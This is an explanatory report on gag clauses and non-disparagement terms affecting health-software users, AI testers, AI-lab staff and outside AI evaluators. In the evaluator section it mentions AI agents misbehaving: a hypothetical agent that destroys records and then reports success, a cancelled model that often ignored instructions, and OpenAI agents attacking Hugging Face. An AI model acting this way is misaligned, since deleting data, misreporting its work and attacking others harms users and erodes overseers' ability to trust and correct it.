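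Some developers' contracts prevented people like her from passing it on. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies these systems, calls such terms "gag clauses" in a plain-language guide, *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022). The hospital signed the contract, but its clinicians saw the faults. Bans on sharing screenshots made it especially hard to report a confusing display, which is difficult to describe in words. ONC names no developers and quotes no contracts in the guide, so it is unclear from the guide how common the clauses were.

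Congress addressed gag clauses in health software contracts in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act set seven conditions that developers must meet for certification, and one protects communications about their products. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that doctors and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. A developer that lost its certification could therefore lose its customers. The rule itself gives clinicians no right to sue.

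The protection took years to reach them. HHS's *21st Century Cures Act* (2019) proposed the detailed rule that March, and the government issued the final version in May 2020. Developers had to comply from 30 June 2020, but ONC did not enforce the requirements until 5 April 2021, more than four years after the act passed.

### Reports that developers cannot restrict

The current text of the rule, in eCFR's *Communications*, covers six subjects: the product's usability, security and interoperability (how well it exchanges data with other systems), users' experiences of it, the ways people have used it, and the developer's business practices in exchanging health data. A developer may restrict communication about these subjects only where the rule expressly permits it.

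Some communications have unqualified protection, which means the developer may not restrict them at all, even if they include confidential information or the developer's intellectual property. Whether a communication has this protection depends on its purpose and, in most cases, on who receives it.

| Purpose | Recipients covered |
|---|---|
| Making a disclosure that the law requires | Not specified |
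| Reporting adverse events, hazards and other unsafe conditions | Government agencies, health care accreditation organisations and patient safety organisations |
| Reporting cybersecurity threats and incidents | Government agencies |
| Reporting unlawful practices, including information blocking (obstructing the exchange of health data) | Government agencies |
| Reporting a developer's failure to meet the certification requirements | ONC and the bodies it authorises to certify products |

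The protection covers reports of a hazard even if nobody has been harmed. Unlike most American whistleblower statutes, it does not require the person reporting to suspect that anyone has broken the law. It extends to any person or entity, which would include the developer's own engineers.

Suppose the nurse tells the developer about the wrong unit, and an engineer emails back in confidence that the same fault has appeared at other hospitals. The nurse may send that email to a government agency or a patient safety organisation, whatever the contract says. The clerk at the insurance broker probably could not share a developer's confidential reply in this way under OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard terms.

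The nurse has less freedom with a journalist or a public incident database, because the rule does not list either as a recipient of hazard reports. She can still describe what she has seen. ONC says, for example, that a developer cannot prevent a blog post about a usability problem unless the post includes something the rule allows the developer to restrict.

### Restrictions that developers may keep

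Developers may still impose five kinds of restriction on communications that lack unqualified protection. For example, they may limit what their own employees and contractors say. A hospital that builds its own record system cannot use this exception to silence the doctors and nurses who use the system, even though it employs them.

Developers may also keep secret the parts of a product that users do not see, and may protect their intellectual property with restrictions no broader than necessary. Those restrictions must still allow "fair use", the unlicensed use of copyrighted material that US law permits for purposes such as criticism. The nurse could therefore publish the screen showing the wrong unit, but the developer could stop her from publishing its confidential explanation of the database error that caused it.

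The conditions for screenshots and videos are more detailed. A developer may forbid people to alter screenshots, except to annotate or resize them, and may require them to share no more than they need to make their point. It may limit videos to things that screenshots cannot show, such as a warning that disappears before anyone can read it. The rule does not mention redaction, although privacy law would normally require a clinician who publishes a screenshot to hide the patient's identity.

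The last exception lets a developer restrict information that people acquire solely by helping to develop or test a product before it reaches the market. The developer must lift this restriction once it releases the product, a requirement missing from Google's preview terms. Even before release, the exception does not cover reports with unqualified protection, so a tester could warn an agency about a hazard. This may not help in practice, because the rule applies only to certified products, and a product in testing may not be certified yet.

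The rule applies only to certified products, so it probably covers prediction software inside a certified record system but may not cover a transcription tool that the hospital buys separately. It also binds only developers, so a hospital that bought its system from someone else could still discipline the nurse for talking to the press.

### Little evidence of compliance

A clinician who has never heard of the rule may still obey the gag clause. Since 2021, a developer whose contracts contain banned terms has had to write to its customers every year to say it will not enforce them. It must remove the terms when it next renews or changes the contract. Until then, a doctor who looks up the contract will find a clause forbidding her to speak, and she won't know that it has no force unless she has seen the letter. The developer sends the letter to the hospital, and the rule does not require the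 hospital to show it to staff.

ONC invites people to report developers that try to restrict them. But there seems to be no public count of how many contracts contained gag clauses, how many developers sent the notices or how many clinicians have since reported a hazard they would previously have kept to themselves. National Law Review reports that ONC has been sending developers notices of nonconformity, but it mentions them in connection with the separate rules on information blocking. Nothing public seems to show that ONC has penalised a developer over a gag clause.

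The rule appears to remain in place after a round of deregulation. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed changes to five of the conditions for developers, but not to the one on communications. ONC published a much narrower final version in October 2026, which takes effect on 28 December. Its page on the changes, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, presents them as a way to reduce developers' costs.

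Those changes will make clinicians' own accounts more valuable. One requirement made developers test the safety of their designs and report the results, but now they will only have to attest that they meet it. ONC is also dropping its requirements that developers supply background information about the prediction tools in their products and manage the risks of those tools. Legal 500 reports that some commenters on the proposal expected hospitals to have to do more of their own checking. Those hospitals will want to hear from others that already use the product.

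### OpenAI's Sora testers

OpenAI announced Sora, which generates short videos, in February 2024. By November the company had released only some demonstration clips, and outsiders wanted to know how well the tool worked. About 300 testers could have told them. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* takes that figure from an open letter by some of the testers.

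The group published the letter, addressed to "corporate AI overlords", on Hugging Face on 26 November. With the letter, they released working access to Sora that let anyone make videos, but not the model itself. OpenAI shut the tool down after about three hours and paused access for its testers.

The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but that they now believed it was using them for free labour and publicity. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve each output before they could share it, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) and Goldman's *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (2024).

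TheWrap describes a harsher restraint, in which OpenAI forced testers to share only positive feedback. That would be a non-disparagement clause, whereas an approval rule lets the company block any clip, flattering or not. The two could have similar results if OpenAI approved only clips that made Sora look good. None of these outlets quotes the contract, so the evidence for either restraint is what the testers claimed.

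OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, replied that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". This answered the complaint about unpaid work but not the one about approval, because an artist can be free to leave a programme and still have no right to publish an unflattering clip. Felix did not mention approval in the statement PetaPixel printed.

Safety is a good reason to hold back a convincing fake video of a politician, which can deceive people, and OpenAI could have defended an approval rule on those grounds. Felix said that the company was still trying to balance creativity with "robust safety measures". But the safety argument is weak for clips with obvious errors, such as a dancer growing a third arm.

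In the statements the press quoted, the artists complained about money, credit and control. They pointed out that investors valued OpenAI at $150 billion while hundreds of artists tested its product for free, and that only a few would win a competition to have their films screened. They did not accuse OpenAI of hiding a danger. But OpenAI credited the artists with helping it prioritise safeguards, so some of them probably knew where those safeguards were weak. If the approval rule worked as they described, a tester would have needed OpenAI's permission to show the public such a weakness.

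The leak was a poor way to expose the restriction. For three hours, people could make and post clips that nobody at OpenAI had selected, which gave the public a less filtered view of Sora. But the artists did not reveal the terms they had accepted or any clip that OpenAI had refused to approve. They also gave strangers access to an unreleased video generator and caused other testers to lose theirs. OpenAI promised to keep supporting artists through grants and events, but it did not announce any change to how testers could share their work.

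### Why nobody can count the lost reports

Cases like these can establish that a restraint existed, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Tesla's agreement is the best documented of the three, because several people who had signed it confirmed the wording and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, discussed it in public. Musk could not explain the agreement's purpose, and many testers were ignoring it anyway, which suggests why Tesla gave it up.

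None of the cases shows how many reports were lost. Rafael Santoni, another of Tesla's testers, said he left at least 90% of his testing unpublished because posting it "would be too much work". Comparing the hours he drove with the hours he posted would therefore overstate the agreement's effect, since the gap was mostly due to time and effort.

Comparing the number of reports before and after a restraint ended would be little better, because other things changed at the same time. Tesla dropped its agreement in an update that also changed the software, and it gave the beta to more drivers that same week. Either change could have affected the number of complaints. The health-record rule took effect in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals.

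The known cases are also unrepresentative, because the clauses that silence people most effectively are the least likely to become known. Tesla's agreement became public after a tester's video caused an uproar, and the Sora testers' complaint became public because some of them rebelled. If everyone had obeyed, journalists might never have heard of either restriction.

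## Staff contracts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

From 2019, OpenAI could cancel departing employees' vested equity, which they had already earned. The public found out only in May 2024. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. In October 2026, some British staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, discovered that their contracts also banned criticism for life. Nobody has reported that Google threatened their shares, but the current employees who complained to the press did so anonymously.

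### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned within hours of each other. Outsiders wondered why people leaving the company explained so little. Kelsey Piper's Vox report *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) gave one reason on 17 May. Piper had seen the exit agreement, which barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke it after signing, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

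Piper's second report, on 22 May, published letters, emails and corporate documents that former employees gave her. They show how the parts of the arrangement worked together.

Technology workers often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity that may be worth far more later, and Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of their pay. OpenAI gave its staff units that entitled them to a share of future profits and vested on a schedule set in the contract. Most people assume that a company cannot take back vested equity, just as it cannot take back last year's salary. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion at the time, so a few years' worth of units could be most of what an employee owned.

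OpenAI held this equity through a separate company. That company's incorporation documents gave it almost unlimited authority to take units back from former employees or stop them from selling. A new employee would have had little reason to study these documents, and this authority had no practical effect until the employee left.

A departing employee received a letter about the units and had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. A release of claims is a promise not to sue the employer over anything that happened during the job, and employers often ask for one in return for severance pay. OpenAI's release also contained the lifetime non-disparagement clause and the duty to keep the agreement secret, so an employee could not agree to the ordinary promise not to sue without accepting those terms too.

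According to Vox, OpenAI gave nothing in return except equity that the employee already held. This was a legal weakness because most contracts require consideration, meaning that each side must give the other something of value. A court might have decided that OpenAI was offering employees only what they already owned. The company could have replied that the equity had always been conditional on a release. Business Insider reports that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

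An employee who signed could still lose her units if she later breached the terms. She could not easily avoid this risk by selling them, because OpenAI was a private company. Its staff could normally sell units only through tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy equity from staff.

Because the arrangement was secret, an employee who was thinking of leaving could not ask former colleagues what they had signed or whether anyone had negotiated better terms. The public could not tell whether a former employee kept quiet because she was content or because she had something to lose. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online appeal published shortly after the Vox reports, claims that OpenAI silenced hundreds of former employees in this way and kept many current ones from realising it.

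### Why people signed

In two cases that Piper examined, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the letter about the units allowed 60 days. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. US age discrimination law usually requires employers to give workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider an offer that asks them to give up age discrimination claims. It gives younger workers no such right.

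Suppose a departing engineer has units worth $2 million and no plans to criticise anyone. She loses nothing that day by signing the release, whereas refusing risks most of her savings to keep a freedom she may never use. A lawyer would have to read the release and the holding company's documents within a week. Even if the lawyer concluded that OpenAI could not legally cancel the units, the engineer might have to sue to get them back, and the company would control when she could sell them. Signing would be a reasonable choice for her even if the whole clause were void.

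One former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own the units but might have no way to sell them. This threat was harder to fight in court because a company doesn't normally have to find buyers for its former employees' equity.

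Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, also refused to sign. The New York Times later reported that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his family's net worth, and that he had been prepared to lose all of it.

Leike criticized OpenAI publicly after leaving. On the day of Piper's first report, he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at the company. He may not have signed the agreement, or he may have signed it and spoken anyway.

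### What Altman and Kwon had signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the next day in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

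The documents in Piper's second report cast doubt on that. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a letter telling a departing employee that she must sign the release to keep her units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement itself.

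Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that Altman did know. His signature shows that he had approved the power he later disowned and could have found it, but it does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign long corporate documents without reading every page. Altman's "this" is also ambiguous. He may have meant the provision or the way his staff were using it, and his signature is little evidence of whether he had seen their emails to departing employees.

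Kwon's signature is harder to explain, because his letter stated the condition in plain language. In a message to staff, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay. Company representatives had been relying on the provision in their dealings with departing staff, so at least some people at OpenAI knew about it, which conflicts with his account of an old mistake that nobody had noticed. Kwon's date helps Altman a little. If the power already existed in 2019, the 2023 documents may have repeated it rather than introduced it, and a signatory could more easily have overlooked it.

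In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, added a three-page declaration. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees about how much he knew. The accusation carries some weight because people who lie in court declarations risk prosecution. However, it is one person's judgement rather than a court's finding, and Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

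### The release of May 2024

On 23 May, the day after the second report, OpenAI announced it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, unless the clause was mutual. In a message to former staff, which CNBC obtained, the company said it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed, so Kokotajlo and others who had refused could expect to keep theirs.

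A mutual clause bars the company and the former employee from criticising each other. OpenAI had some reason to treat these agreements separately, since an employee may have bargained for that protection and might want to keep it. But the company could have let each of them choose, or released them while remaining bound itself. People who could negotiate a mutual clause are also likely to be senior, and may know more than most about how OpenAI makes safety decisions. OpenAI did not announce how many such agreements existed.

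It was also unclear who had received the message. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company emailed some former employees, but few had publicly confirmed their release. The appeal for more confirmations borrows an idea from internet companies that received secret government demands for data. Such a company could post a notice that it had never received a demand, then remove the notice if one arrived, without ever mentioning the demand. Similarly, former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company could say so, and readers could draw conclusions about those who did not.

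Those conclusions would be weak, because a former employee may be free to speak but not want the attention. Because of the secrecy term, someone whom OpenAI had left out could not complain without breaching the agreement, so outsiders could not check the company's claim by waiting for objections.

In a post that summer, Altman wrote that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. CNBC reported that the company also changed its tender offer rules in June to let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones. This mattered because a promise not to cancel units would not have helped people whom the company kept from selling them.

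### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 The Washington Post published a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. They asked the agency to investigate the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements, and made four allegations about them:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
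- The agreements were themselves confidential, even though they contained violations of securities law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The allegation about consent is the most serious, because if employees need the company's consent to report to the authorities, the company learns of the report in advance and can refuse. Secrecy about the agreements could also hide evidence, because an employee who thought her contract broke the SEC's rule might believe she could not show it to the agency.

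SEC Rule 21F-17 also applies to companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The OpenAI complaint alleged a similar requirement. OpenAI's changes in May might not have protected OpenAI from a penalty, since Foot Locker later paid one over a term it had dropped before the SEC contacted it.

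The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every relevant agreement, fine the company for each improper one and require it to tell current and former staff that they could report violations. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Such a policy could help employees who knew about it, but it would not necessarily correct a contract that required them to ask permission first.

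The SEC has not announced any penalty or settlement with OpenAI over these agreements, and the allegations remain unproven. The agency does not normally disclose that it has closed an investigation or that it never opened one. The whistleblowers also sent the complaint letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

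The OpenAI dispute led people to ask what other developers' contracts contained. At the end of June 2024, a critic alleged in an online forum that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise never to disparage the company or reveal that promise. The critic did not accuse Anthropic of withholding vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in the same forum in July that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity. But he said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had decided this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI released former staff from theirs.

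McCandlish also said that people who had already signed were free to reveal it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic. This promise was narrower than a full release. It covered a former employee who thought the company's safety tests were poor, but might not cover one who wanted to criticise its treatment of staff. Some complaints would be hard to classify, such as a claim that managers had pushed a team to finish its tests too quickly.

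He said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, replied that his agreement had very explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him. His reply shows that at least one of the company's agreements was as secret as OpenAI's, though it did not threaten equity he had earned.

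Non-disparagement terms in severance agreements have a more ordinary justification than OpenAI's did. The employer offers money it does not otherwise owe, and an employee who wants to remain free to criticise the company can decline. But if she accepts, the public loses what she knows, which may include information about the company's safety record that other people need.

### The ban on criticism at Google DeepMind

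Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left Google DeepMind on 20 October 2026, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). She had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, and published her farewell letter on her website. She then told the BBC that in principle she was not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Kahawatungu's *Google staff resign in backlash over its AI contracts with military*, a repost of the BBC's report, reports that she spoke anyway because she believed the public should know what was happening and thought that "talking about facts is not criticising".

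That distinction may not protect her, because non-disparagement clauses often cover true statements too. She also went beyond facts when she told the BBC that Google's military work made her ashamed to work there. Whether she broke her contract depends on its exact wording, which the BBC did not print.

Her case shows that such a clause can restrict discussion of public information. HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that Liguori worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids, so she was not revealing the design of a weapons system. She learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, when the company fired American employees who protested against it in 2024. The contract was already public, so only a ban on criticism could stop her from discussing it.

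On 21 October, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, posted on X the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch said he had raised the problem in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

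Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act lets employees make protected disclosures even if their contracts do not mention them. An employee who reads only her contract would not learn this, and she would still have to work out which criticisms qualify. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough to develop superintelligence safely, and that the company seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. A general opinion about Google's governance might not be protected, but evidence that a particular system endangered someone's life could be if he met the stricter conditions for going to the media.

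Staff told the BBC that colleagues were scared to speak about AI safety and military uses because of their contracts. Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, attributes the BBC's sentence, word for word, to a post by Kirsch. Kirsch was probably quoting the BBC, so the post should not count as separate evidence. The BBC also spoke to current employees who asked it not to name them, one because they feared retaliation.

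### Staff protest and Google's reply

Liguori's interview led other British employees to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised the clause openly, while others posted an emoji reading "1984", after Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees, according to IBTimes UK. The restriction in that contract continued indefinitely after employment (Spider's Web, *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*, 2026).

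These employees had to look up the clause, which suggests that many had forgotten it or never noticed it. OpenAI's departing employees knew roughly what they were promising to keep quiet about because they had already done the job, but someone who signs a lifetime ban while starting or continuing a job cannot know what she may later want to warn people about.

The employees linked the clause to the public's need for information about AI. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one told the Post that AI was changing quickly and that hearing from staff was often "the only way" people found out about its harms. This overstates the case, since customers, outside evaluators and regulators also find faults, but few of them see how a company makes its decisions.

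On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires and that this "included removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". The company also said that it encouraged open discussion of safety and had internal channels for staff to raise concerns.

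The change does not apply to existing contracts, and the ban still binds new hires while they work at Google. An engineer who joined under the new terms could criticise the company after leaving, subject to her duty of confidentiality, while a colleague in the same job who signed in 2024 would have to rely on the executive's promise.

Current employees asked Google to remove the clause from their contracts as well. Spider's Web agrees with them that promising not to use a clause is different from deleting it. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to enforce its rights if someone has relied on it, but the company may be able to withdraw the promise after giving notice. A former employee facing a threat would also have to prove what the executive had said in an internal message, which would be unnecessary if a short amendment had removed the clause. Google did not say whether it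 would amend existing contracts, or why it had limited the change to new ones.

A company can give some reasons for restricting criticism by its staff. As Spider's Web points out, an employee may misjudge a risk, lack part of the business context or disagree with a decision the company was entitled to make. Colleagues may also argue less openly if they expect to read about the discussion in a newspaper. But confidentiality clauses already cover private discussions, and defamation law gives a company a remedy for some damaging falsehoods. Neither concern justifies barring someone from giving an honest opinion on public facts 20 years after leaving. A ban during employment is easier to defend, because the employee can end it by resigning.

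One employee doubted that the lifetime ban was enforceable and told the Post that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google may instead have copied a standard term without thinking much about its effect. But the company had notice of the problem once Kirsch made his disclosure in September, and it made its promise to staff only after he and Liguori went public.

### What was written, threatened and enforced

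The DeepMind clause resembled OpenAI's in duration but differed in most other respects.

| | OpenAI's exit agreement, until May 2024 | Google DeepMind's clause in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| When staff signed | On leaving, within seven days in two known cases | While employed, or on joining |
| Duration | For life | No end date |
| Written penalty | Loss of vested equity | None reported |
| Secrecy | Signatories could not acknowledge the agreement | None reported; staff discussed the clause and Kirsch published it |
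| Threats | Letters and emails warned leavers about losing units or being unable to sell them | None reported, though staff feared retaliation |
| Known enforcement | None; OpenAI says it never cancelled vested equity | None; Google says it will not enforce the clause against leavers |
| Remedy | Release for former staff, except from mutual clauses; removal from standard exit paperwork | Promise not to enforce against leavers; no ban after employment for new hires |

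The evidence about OpenAI is stronger, because Vox published signed documents and the company admitted the provision existed. The DeepMind case rests on one contract that the Post reviewed, the clause that Kirsch posted, and the accounts of a few employees, most of them anonymous. Google has confirmed that its contracts contained such a ban, but not how many people signed them.

OpenAI says it never cancelled vested equity. That may well be true, and nobody has publicly produced a counterexample, but it does not resolve the complaint about the threats. A company has no reason to cancel the equity of people who sign and keep quiet, so a fully effective threat would leave no record of enforcement. The people who received the letters also could not have known that OpenAI would later say it had never used this power.

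Liguori and Kirsch criticised Google under their own names after resigning from DeepMind, and the company has not publicly threatened either of them with legal action. The two employees who spoke to the Post still worked at DeepMind, so besides a lawsuit they risked a bad performance review or a missed promotion. Removing the ban on criticising the company after leaving would not protect them from those consequences, and Google's internal policy against retaliation helps them only as far as they trust the managers who apply it.

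## Outside evaluators and the right to publish

Outside evaluators get deeper access to AI systems than ordinary users do, and in return accept limits on what they may publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". Yet in early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

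Evaluators bargain from a weak position because no law guarantees them access and they will want it again for the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies can almost dictate terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had an agreement with OpenAI for five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. AEF-1, the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR has acknowledged that it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers because it works with unreleased models and uses computing power for free.

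### From fact-checking to a veto

Suppose an evaluator had tested the insurance broker's AI agent before the preview and found that it destroyed records and then reported success in 12 of 100 trials. How far readers could trust the published report would depend on what the developer could do to the draft.

If the developer is allowed to check only facts, it can point out that the evaluator misread one log and the true figure is 11. The evaluator decides whether to accept the correction, so the check should make the report more reliable. The developer can still use the check to ask for a gentler tone.

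A right to redact lets the developer remove secrets, such as the description of an internal tool the evaluator used to catch the deletions. Readers still learn that the agent misreported its work in 12% of trials, but they can't check how the evaluator found out. They can allow for this if each gap in the report has a label describing the kind of information removed. Unmarked redactions are much worse because they make the report look complete.

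When the developer must approve the whole text, it could have the 12% figure replaced with "occasional inaccuracies in status messages" without outsiders knowing. Readers can't rule this out even if the developer changed nothing. An evaluator may also leave out a sentence it expects the developer to reject, so comparing the first draft with the last would not show the full effect of the approval requirement.

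A veto lets the developer block a report entirely, which also makes the published reports less trustworthy. If a developer commissions ten evaluations and blocks the three least favorable, the remaining seven give the public a false impression of the product, even if each is honest.

Developers have used several of these arrangements. A questionnaire for AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) offered answers ranging from publication without approval after the model's release to publication by the company itself after review. Another option was an advance promise to reprint an independently written report, unredacted, in the model's documentation. Such a promise is more useful to readers than permission granted afterwards, because the company makes it before knowing the result.

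### What OpenAI's 2025 contracts required

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators who test models before release. Evaluators could use their results in noncommercial research, but had to submit any publication to OpenAI and wait for written approval of the whole text. The excerpt on publication sets no deadline for an answer and does not limit the reasons for refusing, so OpenAI's approval could work as a veto. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular all published reports after such reviews, so OpenAI did not use this power simply to keep evaluators quiet. Outsiders cannot tell whether it refused approval to any other evaluators.

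The definition of confidential information broadened this power by covering OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs and any work an evaluator produced using them. A model counted as non-public if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed publication date, so an evaluator could expect the restriction on its results to loosen once OpenAI released the model.

But some models never launch. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it judged the model unreliable and found that it frequently ignored instructions, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. An evaluator bound by the 2025 wording would have needed OpenAI's permission to describe that behaviour, even after the cancellation. The definition also included unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model, so an evaluator who tested an unreleased early checkpoint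 could remain bound after the finished product went on sale. A milder excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, ends the duty of confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets.

One excerpt permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the evaluator tries to limit them and lets the other party take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts has an exception for a voluntary report to a regulator. One also makes the agreement's terms confidential, which could stop an evaluator from telling readers how much control OpenAI had over its report.

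### The undisclosed funder of FrontierMath

A dispute over the FrontierMath benchmark shows why readers need to know about such terms. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced the benchmark, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. Epoch did not disclose at first that OpenAI had paid for the work. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper.

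A contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that many contributors had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to a large part of the problems and solutions. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was withholding some problems from OpenAI as a check.

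The contract kept the funding and OpenAI's access to the answers secret, and readers needed to know about both to judge the score. A mathematician who knew about the funding might also have refused to write problems for a company whose products she disliked. The contract did not require Epoch to change a score or hide a result. Epoch later tested the public version of o3, which scored only about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's December score does not prove that OpenAI trained the model on the answers, because OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power for the earlier test.

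Some evaluators now voluntarily disclose the circumstances of their work. AEF-1 includes questions for them about testing conditions and conflicts of interest, according to NPR. An evaluator can answer fully only if its contract allows it, so it should secure that right before signing.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. The investigation was scheduled for two days at OpenAI but took six, over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they would have written their report from an incomplete record.

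They then had more material than three people could read. They reported that they had relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). More time would probably have improved the report more than looser confidentiality terms would have.

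OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's review had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers cannot verify this from the final version, which shows where information was redacted but not which points were more prominent in an earlier draft.

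The researchers also said they worried that developers might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this risk had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. OpenAI could have this influence without a contractual right, because it could decide whom to invite next time. The admission should make readers a little more cautious about the report's tone, but it also makes the researchers more credible, since they could easily have kept it to themselves.

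### The talks of October 2026

Amodei made his pledge on 12 September in an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He proposed embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI then set out seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the developer time to fix problems before the assessor publishes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles would let assessors control their findings and developers protect sensitive information.

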